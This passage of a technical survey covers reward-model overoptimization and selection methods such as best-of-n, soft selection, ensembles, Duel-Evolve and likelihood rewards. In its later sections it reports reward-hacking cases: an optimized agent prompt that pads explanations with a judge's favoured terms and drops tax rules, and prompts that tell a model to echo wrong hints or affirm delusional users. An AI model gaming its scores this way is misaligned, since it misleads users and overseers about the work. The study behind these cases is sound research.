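In the best-of-n formula, the curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve returns to that level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so a curve that peaked at n = 10 would not fall back to the level of a single response until about n = 740.

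Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak gold score. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy any faster, at least in this comparison of two sizes. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

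*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, traced part of the overoptimization problem to the Bradley–Terry loss, which lets a reward model's internal states vary too much in size and so produces extreme scores. They added a penalty that keeps the scores in each training batch summing to about zero. A policy trained with the improved reward model wrote answers 40 percent shorter on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, and its win rate rose by 7 percent. The effect of preference dataset size remains less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit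 law for it.

The gold model also leaves out errors in human judgment. If human raters prefer answers that only look right, the gold model has learned the same preference, and the experiment counts those answers as truly good.

### Which errors cause a decline

Random noise in the scores does not necessarily make the chosen candidate worse as the pool grows. Gao and colleagues consider a case where the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, then on average half of a candidate's advantage in score reflects higher quality. The winner will usually be worse than its score indicates, but a larger pool still gives a better winner on average.

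Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an error equal for all candidates does no harm, because best-of-n still picks the same one. The arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores is harmless for the same reason.

The damage comes from errors that lift bad candidates to the top, and it takes very few of them. Consider a toy case in which true quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the scorer reports it exactly, except that 1 percent of candidates are worthless and get the top score. For the customer with the failed data exports, these might be emails announcing a repair that nobody has made. A single one in the pool is enough to win. The chance that a pool of n contains none is 0.99^n, and the best of n honest candidates has an average quality of n/(n+1), so

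expected true quality = 0.99^n × n/(n+1)

| Candidates (n) | Expected score of the winner | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

True quality peaks at n = 9 and n = 10, which give exactly the same value. From n = 69 onwards, the winner is worse on average than a candidate picked at random. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal this problem, because the scorer ranks about 98 percent of random pairs correctly. Quality falls much faster than in Gao and colleagues' formula because all the scorer's errors are at the very top of the ranking.

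### Four shapes of the true-reward curve

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking for systems that select answers without retraining the policy. It considers a setting, such as n, for which higher values increase both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence. *Inference-time reward hacking* occurs if raising the setting past some value lowers the expected true reward while the expected proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. The paper calls the value with the highest expected true reward the *hacking threshold*.

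In the toy case, hacking by this definition begins just after n = 10. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's definition requires a result worse than the base policy's, so under it hacking begins only at n = 69. A builder who compares best-of-n only with a single draw could therefore miss most of the decline.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes for the curve of the chosen candidate's true quality against n. The shape depends on whether true quality rises or falls with the proxy score among the lowest-scoring candidates and among the highest-scoring ones.

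| Shape of the true-reward curve | At the low end, true quality | At the high end, true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | rises | rises |
| Reward hacking (up, then down) | rises | falls |
| "Reward grokking" (down, then up) | falls | rises |
| Immediate decline | falls | falls |

The effect also depends on how common the overrated answers are. In a numerical example by Wahi, a policy chooses among five outputs and has an average true reward of 0.31. If the proxy overrates two rare outputs, the average true reward under best-of-n rises to 0.68 as n grows, then falls towards 0.10. If the proxy instead gives the top score to a worthless output that the policy produces half the time, the average falls from the first extra draw. A rare error may therefore have no visible effect in a test with small pools but determine most of the results in a test with large ones.

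The best-of-n curve has at most one turning point when true reward has a single peak along the proxy ranking, but it can have more when there are two peaks. Khalaf and colleagues therefore go too far in stating the one-turn limit for any bounded true reward. Suppose true reward is 1 for candidates between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy ranking and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward of the chosen candidate rises to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.27 at n = 25, rises to 0.70 at n = 250 and falls to 0.37 at n = 1,000, so the curve turns three times.

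In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. They made a proxy by reversing the order of the top-scoring summaries and leaving the rest unchanged. The true reward of best-of-n eventually fell as n grew, and reversing a larger share of the summaries made this reward hacking worse.

The second experiment used proxies whose errors arose from training. A gold reward model scored 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs. For half of the proxies, they added random errors to 25 percent of the labels. Some proxies trained on clean labels still produced the up-and-down curve, but it was more pronounced with label errors and with less data. With other proxies, the true reward fell from the start, and with a few it recovered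 late. The experiment shows that these curves occur with learned reward models, but it doesn't show how often they would occur with a strong one, because the proxies had only 44 million parameters.

### Why a small KL divergence does not guarantee safety

Best-of-n never moves far from the original policy by the usual measure, because selection can make an answer at most n times as likely as before. The KL divergence has a simple upper bound, with log standing for the natural logarithm:

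KL(best-of-n, original policy) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

The bound is 1.40 at n = 10 and 3.86 at n = 128. It is exact when no two candidates can tie. In the toy case, the worthless candidates all tie for the top score, so the exact value at n = 128 is lower, about 3.81.

KL divergences this small can still be enough for a policy to reach an exploit that the original policy already produces sometimes. If the original policy produces some kind of bad answer with probability p, a policy that produces only that kind can have a KL divergence from the original of just log(1/p). That is 4.6 for an exploit that appears once in a hundred answers and 0.69 for one that appears in half of them.

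Proxy error also depends on the direction in which a policy moves away from the original, not just the distance. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the proxy overrates. A policy at a KL divergence of 0.28 produces the overrated output 15 percent of the time, down from 33 percent. Another policy, at a divergence of only 0.013, produces it 40 percent of the time, so it has the larger proxy error despite being closer to the original.

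KL divergence limits how much the average proxy error can grow. If the errors on individual answers span a range of width M, the average can change by at most M × √(KL/2). In the toy case M is 1, so the average error can never change by more than 1. The KL limit exceeds 1 from n = 20 onwards, which makes it useless for the pool sizes at which most of the damage occurs.

The same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization under different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in gold score. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to that limit, while three common training methods fell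 well short. Best-of-n can thus optimize a proxy hard while staying close to the original policy, which is useful with a good proxy but risky otherwise.

### Robots that choose among 75 actions

An agent that acts repeatedly has many chances to pick an overrated candidate. Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (November 2026). The robot's policy, π0.5, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. At each decision, the policy proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a verifier predicts the result of each. The robot carries out the start of the sequence with the best predicted result, then decides again.

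The verifier is a physics simulator that weights safety and task progress equally. Khattar and colleagues gave it one of three faults: random errors in the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, or a simulated arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The faults affected only the scoring, so the researchers could score each chosen action again with the accurate simulator. They ran 60 tasks ten times for each setting and counted an episode as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

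| Tasks and verifier | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 tasks, accurate verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 tasks, faulty verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
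| Handing over a soda, position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Across all 60 tasks, more candidates still helped a little, even with a faulty verifier. The faults eliminated about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the possible reduction in violations. The researchers chose the last four rows because they show the effect strongly. The soda and banana rows cover only ten episodes per setting, so the fall from 50 to 10 percent is from five successes to one. Results on the obstacle tasks partly recovered at 75 candidates.

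A separate analysis by Khattar and colleagues gives better evidence about the mechanism. They took saved decisions with 75 candidates each, applied a rule that accepts only actions the verifier predicts to be safe, and varied how many of the candidates the rule could consider. The accepted action was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when the rule considered 5 candidates, and in 161 when it considered all 75. A stricter filter on the verifier's predictions could not remove these cases, because the verifier had predicted no violation in any of them.

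The controlled faults make the cause clear, but they are also the experiment's main limitation. A learned verifier may make subtler or more task-dependent mistakes, and the results don't show how often those would reach the top of the ranking.

### Softer selection

Drawing fewer candidates is the simplest remedy, provided the builder knows when to stop. Another is to keep the large pool but not always take the top scorer. In *soft best-of-n*, the system picks candidate i at random with a probability that rises with its score s(i):

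probability of picking i = exp(λ × s(i)) / Σ exp(λ × s(j))

The sum runs over all candidates in the pool. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance of being chosen, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the toy case with a very large pool, λ = 11 gives an expected true quality of 0.82, about as good as the best result from ordinary best-of-n. Expected quality is only 0.64 at λ = 2, because the choice is too random, and 0.65 at λ = 50, because worthless candidates are chosen too often. Like MetaScale's exploration weight, λ has to fit the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ.

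Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the setting using a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and looks for the point where increasing the setting further would no longer raise the expected true reward. For ordinary best-of-n in the toy case, the exact solution is n = 9.49, which the algorithm would round to 9. In the experiment with 60,000 summaries, soft selection with a tuned λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10 percent once n reached roughly 50, even when the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 percent.

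HedgeTune therefore needs true scores, which might come from people or from a judge too expensive for everyday use. It needs enough of them to include the rare errors. A sample of 100 answers from the toy case has a 37 percent chance of containing no worthless candidate, in which case the algorithm would not limit n. Khalaf and colleagues also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which draws the pool size at random. It closely approximates the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence, but it needs the same tuning because it optimizes the same flawed score.

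In the robot experiment, soft selection helped modestly. With 75 candidates and an arm that was too weak, it raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent and lowered violations from 7.8 to 5.2 percent. Safe completion rose from 47.8 to 52.2 percent with an arm that was too strong, but only from 44.5 to 45.8 percent with position errors. These gains come from the best of four settings on the same 60 tasks, so they probably overstate the gain on new tasks. No single setting was best for all three faults.

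Oddly, two of these results are above the 49.8 percent that the accurate verifier reached with ordinary best-of-n. This could be chance, or it could be because the verifier looks only five control steps ahead, so even its accurate score is a proxy for finishing the task.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose the simpler rule of picking at random from a fixed top fraction of the pool. In a large pool from the toy case, one in ten candidates in the top tenth is worthless, and the rest have an average quality of about 0.95. Picking at random from that top tenth gives an average quality of 0.86, which is better than ordinary best-of-n at any pool size, and drawing more candidates doesn't make it worse. But the fraction has to be larger than the share of overrated candidates. Picking from the top hundredth would return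 only worthless ones.

Sriraman and Block also defend ordinary best-of-n. They measure success by win rate, how often the chosen answer beats a random answer from the original policy. They prove that no other selection rule has a much better worst-case guarantee on this measure than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. But win rate doesn't measure how much worse a losing answer is. A slightly clumsy email and one that falsely promises a repair each count as one loss, so the result is less reassuring for agents whose worst mistakes do serious harm.

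### Penalties for uncertain scores and reward-model ensembles

A system can also distrust high scores that look unreliable. One way to do this is to score each candidate with several reward models and subtract a penalty for disagreement:

cautious score = average score − k × standard deviation of the scores

Suppose three reward models give plan A scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and plan B scores of 1.0, 1.6 and 4.0. Plan B has the higher average, 2.2 against 2.0. But if the system uses a cautious score, the average minus k standard deviations, with k = 1, plan B gets about 0.9 and plan A about 1.9, so the system picks plan A. This works only if the models use a common scale. Adding a constant to one model's scores would leave the ranking by averages unchanged but distort the measured disagreement.

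The penalty helps only if the models' scores differ on the candidates they overrate. If all three had mistakenly scored plan B at 4.0, the penalty would be zero. Wahi warns that a guarantee about uncertainty on ordinary answers may not hold for the unusual answers that a search finds. A penalty that is too strong can also rule out a good plan just because it is unfamiliar.

A different form of pessimism penalizes candidates that are improbable under the original policy. One such method, by Audrey Huang and colleagues, uses chi-squared divergence. In theory, it achieves a higher expected true reward than best-of-n when the reward model's average squared error is small. Sriraman and Block report that, in practice, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better, either in quality or in the number of samples needed. They also prove that the penalized method can have a much lower win rate than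 their own top-fraction rule.

An ensemble can also use the average score without any penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyse this for a policy that perfectly optimizes reward under a KL penalty. If the reward models' errors are independent and average zero, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy optimized for the gold reward as the number of models, m, grows. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so four times as many models would halve it.

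If the models in an ensemble share a bias, adding more of them brings the average closer to the biased score. In the toy case, a second scorer that correctly gave the worthless candidates 0 would lower their average to 0.5, and they would rarely be chosen from a pool of any size. If the second scorer made the same error as the first, their average would stay at 1 and the curve would not change.

A shared error matters more when the KL penalty is weaker. In the optimal policy, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its odds against a correctly scored answer by e^(1/β), where β is the penalty coefficient. This factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.2. Builders often fine-tune all members of an ensemble from the same base model, which makes shared errors more likely. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments, but they cite earlier ones in which ensembles reduced reward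 hacking without eliminating it. An ensemble failed in an agent-training test described in the section on AgentPRM.

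## Duel-Evolve: ranking candidates by a model's own comparisons

In *Duel-Evolve*, Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a language model write many candidate solutions to a problem, then ask the same model to compare pairs of them. They fit a new Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons for each problem, and show strong candidates to the language model to build on when it writes new ones. Unlike MetaScale and the best-of-n experiments, Duel-Evolve doesn't need a reward model or verifier that existed before the task began.

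### From verdicts to scores

The model judges each pair twice, with the order of the candidates swapped. Duel-Evolve keeps the verdict only if the same candidate wins both times, which removes comparisons decided by position alone. It then looks for the scores θ that make this expression as large as possible:

Σ log σ(θ(winner) − θ(loser)) − Σ θ(i)² / (2s²)

The first sum runs over all the verdicts so far and the second over all the candidates. The second sum comes from a prior that scores follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s. This prior fixes the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores. It also stops a single win from implying an infinite gap between two scores, as it could under the first sum alone.

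Suppose s is 1 and plan A beats plan B in their only comparison. The fitted scores are 0.34 and −0.34, so the model predicts that A would win 66 percent of further comparisons. After ten straight wins, the scores are 1.06 and −1.06, and the predicted win rate is 89 percent. The curvature of the expression at its peak gives each score an approximate standard deviation. In this example, the standard deviation falls from 1 before any comparison to 0.90 after one and 0.72 after ten.

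### Thompson sampling over pairs

Duel-Evolve chooses which candidates to compare by *Thompson sampling*. For each candidate, it draws a random number from a bell curve with that candidate's mean and standard deviation. It then pairs the candidates with the highest draws. Comparing every pair would take a lot of computation, and most comparisons between weak candidates would be wasted.

Suppose plan A has a score of 1.2 and plan B a score of 0.9, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. Plan C has a score of only 0.5, but it has been compared only a few times, so its standard deviation is 1.0. B's draw will exceed A's 24 percent of the time, and C's will exceed A's 25 percent of the time, so C still has a reasonable chance of being tried. If more comparisons reduce C's standard deviation to 0.3 without changing its score, its chance of exceeding A drops to 5 percent.

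MetaScale's uncertainty bonus has a similar purpose, but its exploration weight has to suit the scale of the reward model's scores. Thompson sampling doesn't need this adjustment because its standard deviations are in the same units as the scores.

The full search repeats these steps:

1. Fit the scores to all the verdicts so far.
2. Choose a batch of pairs by Thompson sampling and have the model judge them.
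3. Choose a few parents, some by Thompson sampling and some because they are new and uncertain. Show them to the model with their scores, and ask it to find their flaws and write something better.

Duel-Evolve also stops comparing candidates that, by its estimate, are very unlikely to be the best. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the highest score.

### Results in mathematics and programming

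Karlekar and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The 4-billion-parameter version answered 150 multiple-choice problems from MathBench, and the 27-billion-parameter version wrote programs for 99 problems from LiveCodeBench. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test.

On MathBench, accuracy rose from 57 to 90 percent in the first ten generations and reached 94 percent by the 64th. The best baseline scored 20 or 22 points lower (the paper gives both figures), a gap of at least 30 of the 150 problems, which is too large to attribute to chance. The baselines included a majority vote over many answers, best-of-n with the same pairwise judging, and two other iterative methods: Feedback Descent, which keeps improving a single solution, and GEPA, which evolves a prompt and had access to correctness labels.

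On LiveCodeBench, Duel-Evolve solved 37.4 percent of the problems, over 12 points more than Feedback Descent or GEPA. Best-of-n was more competitive on this benchmark, and GEPA did not beat it, so the lead over the strongest baseline may be smaller than 12 points. The judge also received each program's results on one to four public tests, so its verdicts were not based only on the model's own assessment.

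The search takes a lot of compute. Each mathematics problem requires 150 generations of 12 new candidates, or 1,800 candidates in total, plus the comparisons. The programming runs generated up to 8,000 candidates per problem. Most of the gain on MathBench came within the first 120 or so candidates.

These results suggest that a small model can recognize a good solution much more reliably than it can write one. However, MathBench questions have four options, so a large pool will often contain the right answer, and the main difficulty is picking it. On MathBench, the judge was instructed to look for "the most convincing reasoning", and in school and college mathematics a convincing argument is usually correct. But the most convincing email to an unhappy customer might be one that falsely reports a repair. Karlekar and colleagues acknowledge that Duel-Evolve will amplify a consistent bias in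 the judge, such as a preference for confidence over correctness.

### The Prompt Duel Optimizer and cyclic preferences

The Prompt Duel Optimizer searches for one prompt to use on a whole class of tasks. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) use two prompts to answer the same question and ask a judge which answer is better. The optimizer keeps a separate record for each pair of prompts and ranks each prompt by its *Copeland score*, the number of rivals it beats more than half the time.

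It also uses Thompson sampling, but draws win rates for pairs of prompts instead of scores for individual prompts. The first prompt in a duel is one that beats the most rivals by these drawn rates. Its opponent is the rival with the highest drawn chance of beating it, excluding those it has already clearly beaten. At intervals, a language model writes variations on the leading prompts, which replace the weakest ones.

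The two ranking rules differ when preferences do not fit a single scale. A judge might prefer plan A to plan B because A deals with the cause of the failed exports, B to plan C because B is quicker, and C to A because C puts the customer in touch with a person. Suppose each of these preferences holds 70 percent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would need to score A above B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and B above C and C above A by the same amount. This is impossible because the three differences must add up to zero. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives all three plans the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair, and more data would reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting this prediction.

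Copeland scores do not break the tie, since each plan beats one rival. But the separate records for each pair still show a 70 percent win rate, so the builder can tell that the plans form a cycle rather than being equally good.

Uneven sampling can also create a false winner. If the judge compares A with B ten times as often as it compares the other pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A 0.36, C 0 and B −0.36. A ranks first only because it was compared most often with B, the candidate it tends to beat. This could happen in practice because Thompson sampling deliberately compares some pairs more often than others. The risk is greater for tasks judged subjectively than for mathematics, where a correct answer should beat every wrong one.

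The rules can disagree even without a cycle:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rivals beaten | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 2 | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 1 | 70% |
| C | 45% | 5% | – | 0 | 25% |

Copeland scores put A first because it beats both rivals. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores follow the average win rate and put B first, even though B loses to A in most of their comparisons. Without C, both rules would put A first. Bradley–Terry uses the size of a win, which helps when large wins reflect large differences in quality. Copeland scores treat a 51 percent win rate like a 99 percent one, so they are less sensitive to one lopsided matchup but more sensitive to noise in close ones.

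Wu, Verma and colleagues tested their optimizer on 16 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the prompts and judging the duels. Among methods that use no answer labels, the optimizer had the highest accuracy on 13 tasks. On a task about working out who is lying, it reached 94.2 percent, against 86.1 for the best alternative. But at least four of the 13 leads were under one point, well within the variation between runs.

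The results also depended heavily on the judge. When two prompts gave different answers to a geometry question, Llama picked the better answer 59 percent of the time. The winning prompt scored 59.8 percent on that task. Using answer labels to choose from the same pool would have given 71.2 percent, so the judge missed better prompts in the pool. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked the better answer 87 percent of the time, and the optimizer found better prompts with it as the judge.

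Llama also gave the final scores on open-ended questions, which could have favoured prompts chosen by Llama. Wu, Verma and colleagues therefore had four models from other families rescore a sample of the answers. Their method still scored higher than the main rival under all four, by 0.09 to 0.20 points on a five-point scale. This makes a bias peculiar to Llama an unlikely explanation for the lead, but the models could still share a preference for certain styles.

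### Comparing only attempts with the same test result

When a task has tests, no judge is needed to determine which attempts succeeded. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons only to distinguish between attempts with the same test result. Its method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, trains agents to fix software bugs.

Ordinary training gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If every attempt at a task fails, each reward equals the group's average, so the agent learns nothing. But one attempt may have found the right file and nearly fixed the bug, while another searched aimlessly.

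The method has the current policy compare pairs of trajectories from the same task with the same test result. For failed attempts, the policy chooses the one that made more useful progress and marks the preference as slight, clear or strong. A Bradley–Terry fit that gives stronger preferences more weight turns these verdicts into scores. After further processing, each attempt gets a number q between −1 and 1, and its reward becomes

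reward = test result + a × q

The size of the adjustment, a, can differ between failed attempts (a₀) and passing ones (a₁), but the two values must add up to less than 1. The lowest possible reward for a pass is 1 − a₁ and the highest for a failure is a₀, so every pass outranks every failure. In the main experiments, a₀ was 0.15 and a₁ was 0, so a failed attempt could earn at most 0.15, even if the judge rated it highly, while a pass earned 1.

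This prevents a failed attempt that impresses the judge from earning more than one that passes the tests. It also avoids comparing Bradley–Terry scores across tasks, where their zero points differ. The judge sees actions and their results but not the agent's written reasoning, so an agent cannot win a comparison just by explaining itself well.

The protection has limits. An attempt that passes by exploiting a weak test still outranks every honest failure, and when all attempts fail, the judge alone determines what the agent learns. Some training methods also divide rewards by their spread within the group, which can undo the effect of a small a₀. If four failed attempts receive 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15, this division gives the best one a learning signal of 1.41. A single pass among four attempts, with no adjustments for the failures, would get 1.73, so the failure the judge ranked highest would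 be reinforced almost as strongly as a real success. Without the division, the signals would be 0.20 and 1.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the method raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 32.1 to 34.7 percent after 400 training steps. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4 to 35.5 percent after 270 steps. Random adjustments of the same size did not help, which suggests that the comparisons carried useful information. The gains are modest, and the reported spread comes only from repeated tests of each trained model, not from repeated training runs.

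When the policy compares its own attempts, it is given a correct fix for the fault, which the agent never receives while working. Duel-Evolve's judge has no such reference solution. The results therefore do not show that a policy could rank its failures equally well without one.

### When the winning prompt contains an exploit

If a persuasive error misleads Duel-Evolve's judge, the result is one bad answer. A prompt optimizer writes instructions that an agent follows on every later task, so an exploit in the winning prompt can affect all of them. Wahi notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that people can at least read a prompt and restore an earlier version. But a one-line edit may change behaviour a great deal, so limiting the length of edits does not limit their effects.

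Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a production system that checks contracts against company rules. An agent had to find clauses that broke the rules and explain what was wrong, and a language model judged whether each explanation matched a human reviewer's. An optimizer changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent's precision in finding rule-breaking clauses did not change.

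The test suites for this kind of work had fewer than 20 cases each, so the percentages are uncertain. The starting rate may also have been unfairly low. Wahi reports that the judge failed another correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so some explanations that passed after the change may have been sound before it. Even so, it would have been wrong to take the higher pass rate as evidence of better contract checking.

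In another incident, a software bug labelled a contract compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the system counted this as an error. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the prompt. The score improved, but the new prompt would have made the agent worse at catching missing tax clauses in later contracts.

Wahi's system now withholds some cases from the models that write and review prompt changes. This helps detect prompts that memorize particular cases, but the preamble would probably raise the score on unseen cases too, because the same judge would assess them. The separate measure of defect-finding precision exposed the problem. Fixed rules also block some harmful edits, such as instructions to read files, even if a language model has accepted them, but a preamble of approved vocabulary doesn't break any of these rules.

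### Whether hacks in prompts are easier to see

An exploit that a model learns through reinforcement learning is stored in its weights, where nobody can read it directly. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* tests whether the same kind of exploit is easier to detect in a prompt. The researchers used GEPA to optimize prompts for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three settings with flawed proxy rewards. The table shows a high-scoring prompt from each setting.

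| Setting | What the prompt instructs | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half with a hint at a wrong answer | Repeat any answer given earlier in the conversation, even if it is wrong | 0.86 | 0.40 | 94% |
| Users who ask about delusional ideas | Affirm the ideas of users who trust AI, and correct sceptical users | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word puzzles that ask for self-criticism | Call every step valid and never express doubt | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

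For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on the same rewards with reinforcement learning. They then had a language model check, for each response that hacked the reward, whether the prompt or the trained model's written reasoning stated the hack. Among models that hacked often, the prompts stated it more consistently than the reasoning did. In the setting with delusional ideas, the trained model rarely wrote why it agreed with some users and not others.

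Readable hacks are also easier to remove. When another language model deleted the instructions that produced them, hacking decreased and true reward rose, while proxy reward fell. In one case the edit removed the rules for sorting users by trust and left only the advice to respond with sympathy, explain the lack of evidence and suggest professional help.

The comparison favours prompts in some ways. The researchers chose hacks simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning, so the trained model had little need to mention them. In most runs they also told the optimizer to look for hacks, although prompts seemed easier to monitor even without that instruction. A few prompts caused hacking without stating it. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much proxy reward as reinforcement learning did, so a prompt with no visible hack does not prove that a reward is safe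 to train on.

The language model checking for hacks also had information about which hack to look for. Someone reviewing the contract agent's prompt would have seen the preamble but could easily have mistaken it for a house style. To recognize it as an exploit, the reviewer would have needed to know that the judge rewarded the preamble's terms.

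## Likelihood rewards: scoring reasoning by the probability of text

Unlike Duel-Evolve, which needs a judge's verdicts to score anything, a likelihood reward needs only the probability of a text. How much a builder can trust that probability depends largely on which text is scored.

A likelihood is *anchored* if it is the probability of a known correct answer. The policy can't change that answer, so it can raise its score only by writing reasoning that makes the answer more probable. An *unanchored* likelihood is the probability of text the policy itself wrote, so the policy can raise its score just by writing something more predictable.

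### Reasoning via Planning

Reasoning via Planning, the 2023 search method of Hao and colleagues, has no known answer against which to check its likelihood scores. One language model proposes possible next steps, predicts the situation each would lead to, and scores the steps. The search can use a step's log-probability (how typical it is), the probability of "Yes" (the model's own assessment of it), and *agreement among samples*, which measures how consistently the model predicts the step's result. In a word problem, each step is a sub-question that the model answers several times. The score is the share of samples that give the most common answer, so it is 0.7 if seven of ten samples give 48, and a wrong answer scores 1 if the model gives it every time.

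The best score depends on the task. In Blocksworld, the search succeeded 46 percent of the time with the step's log-probability alone, 14 percent with the probability of "Yes" alone, and 2 percent with no score. Combining the log-probability with a count of satisfied goals raised success to 88 percent.

On 300 GSM8K word problems, log-probability improved accuracy only when the search was very short. Adding it to the agreement score raised accuracy from 35.0 to 37.3 percent with one round of search, but lowered it from 44.7 to 42.3 percent with ten. When the system combined the answers from all ten rounds, log-probability lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.3 percent, while the "Yes" score raised it from 49.0 to 50.3 percent.

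These GSM8K differences amount to at most 14 problems, but Hao and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A step in Blocksworld is a short command, such as "pick up the orange block", so its probability mostly reflects the choice of move. A step in a word problem is a free-form sentence, and much of its log-probability comes from wording unrelated to the mathematics. The "Yes" score suits word problems better than Blocksworld, because a model can often spot an arithmetic slip after making it, while judging a Blocksworld move still requires planning several moves ahead.

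### The probability of a known answer

Training data often includes correct answers, which makes an anchored score possible. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, describe a method called VeriFree, which uses the plain probability of that answer as the reward:

reward = P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose the policy would answer correctly 30 percent of the time after a certain piece of reasoning. A program that samples one answer and checks it gives a reward of 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same, but the training signal is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which answer the policy sampled. The averages match only if a single string counts as correct. If the reference answer is "8/5", a good checker would also accept "1.6", but VeriFree gives no credit for the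 probability of "1.6".

Zhou and colleagues trained models on about 61,000 questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. Their method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MMLU-Pro from 59.8 to 67.2 percent, while training with a separate verifier model reached 65.9 percent. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored about the same, at 46.9 and 47.0 percent.

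*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaced the probability of the whole answer with the average probability of its tokens, because one low-probability token can dominate a product. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is about 0.006. Raising the first probability to 0.05 makes the product five times as large, although the policy still gives a much higher probability to a different first word, perhaps a synonym. The average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

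RLPR also subtracts the score the answer would get with no reasoning, to reward only what the reasoning contributes, and sets any negative result to zero. But this baseline is the same for every response to a question, so it cancels out in training that compares those responses, except where a score falls below the baseline and is set to zero.

On seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 53.6 percent after RLPR training. A model trained with a separate verifier averaged 52.0 percent, and Yu and colleagues' reproduction of VeriFree averaged 49.4 percent.

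### Why long answers need logarithms

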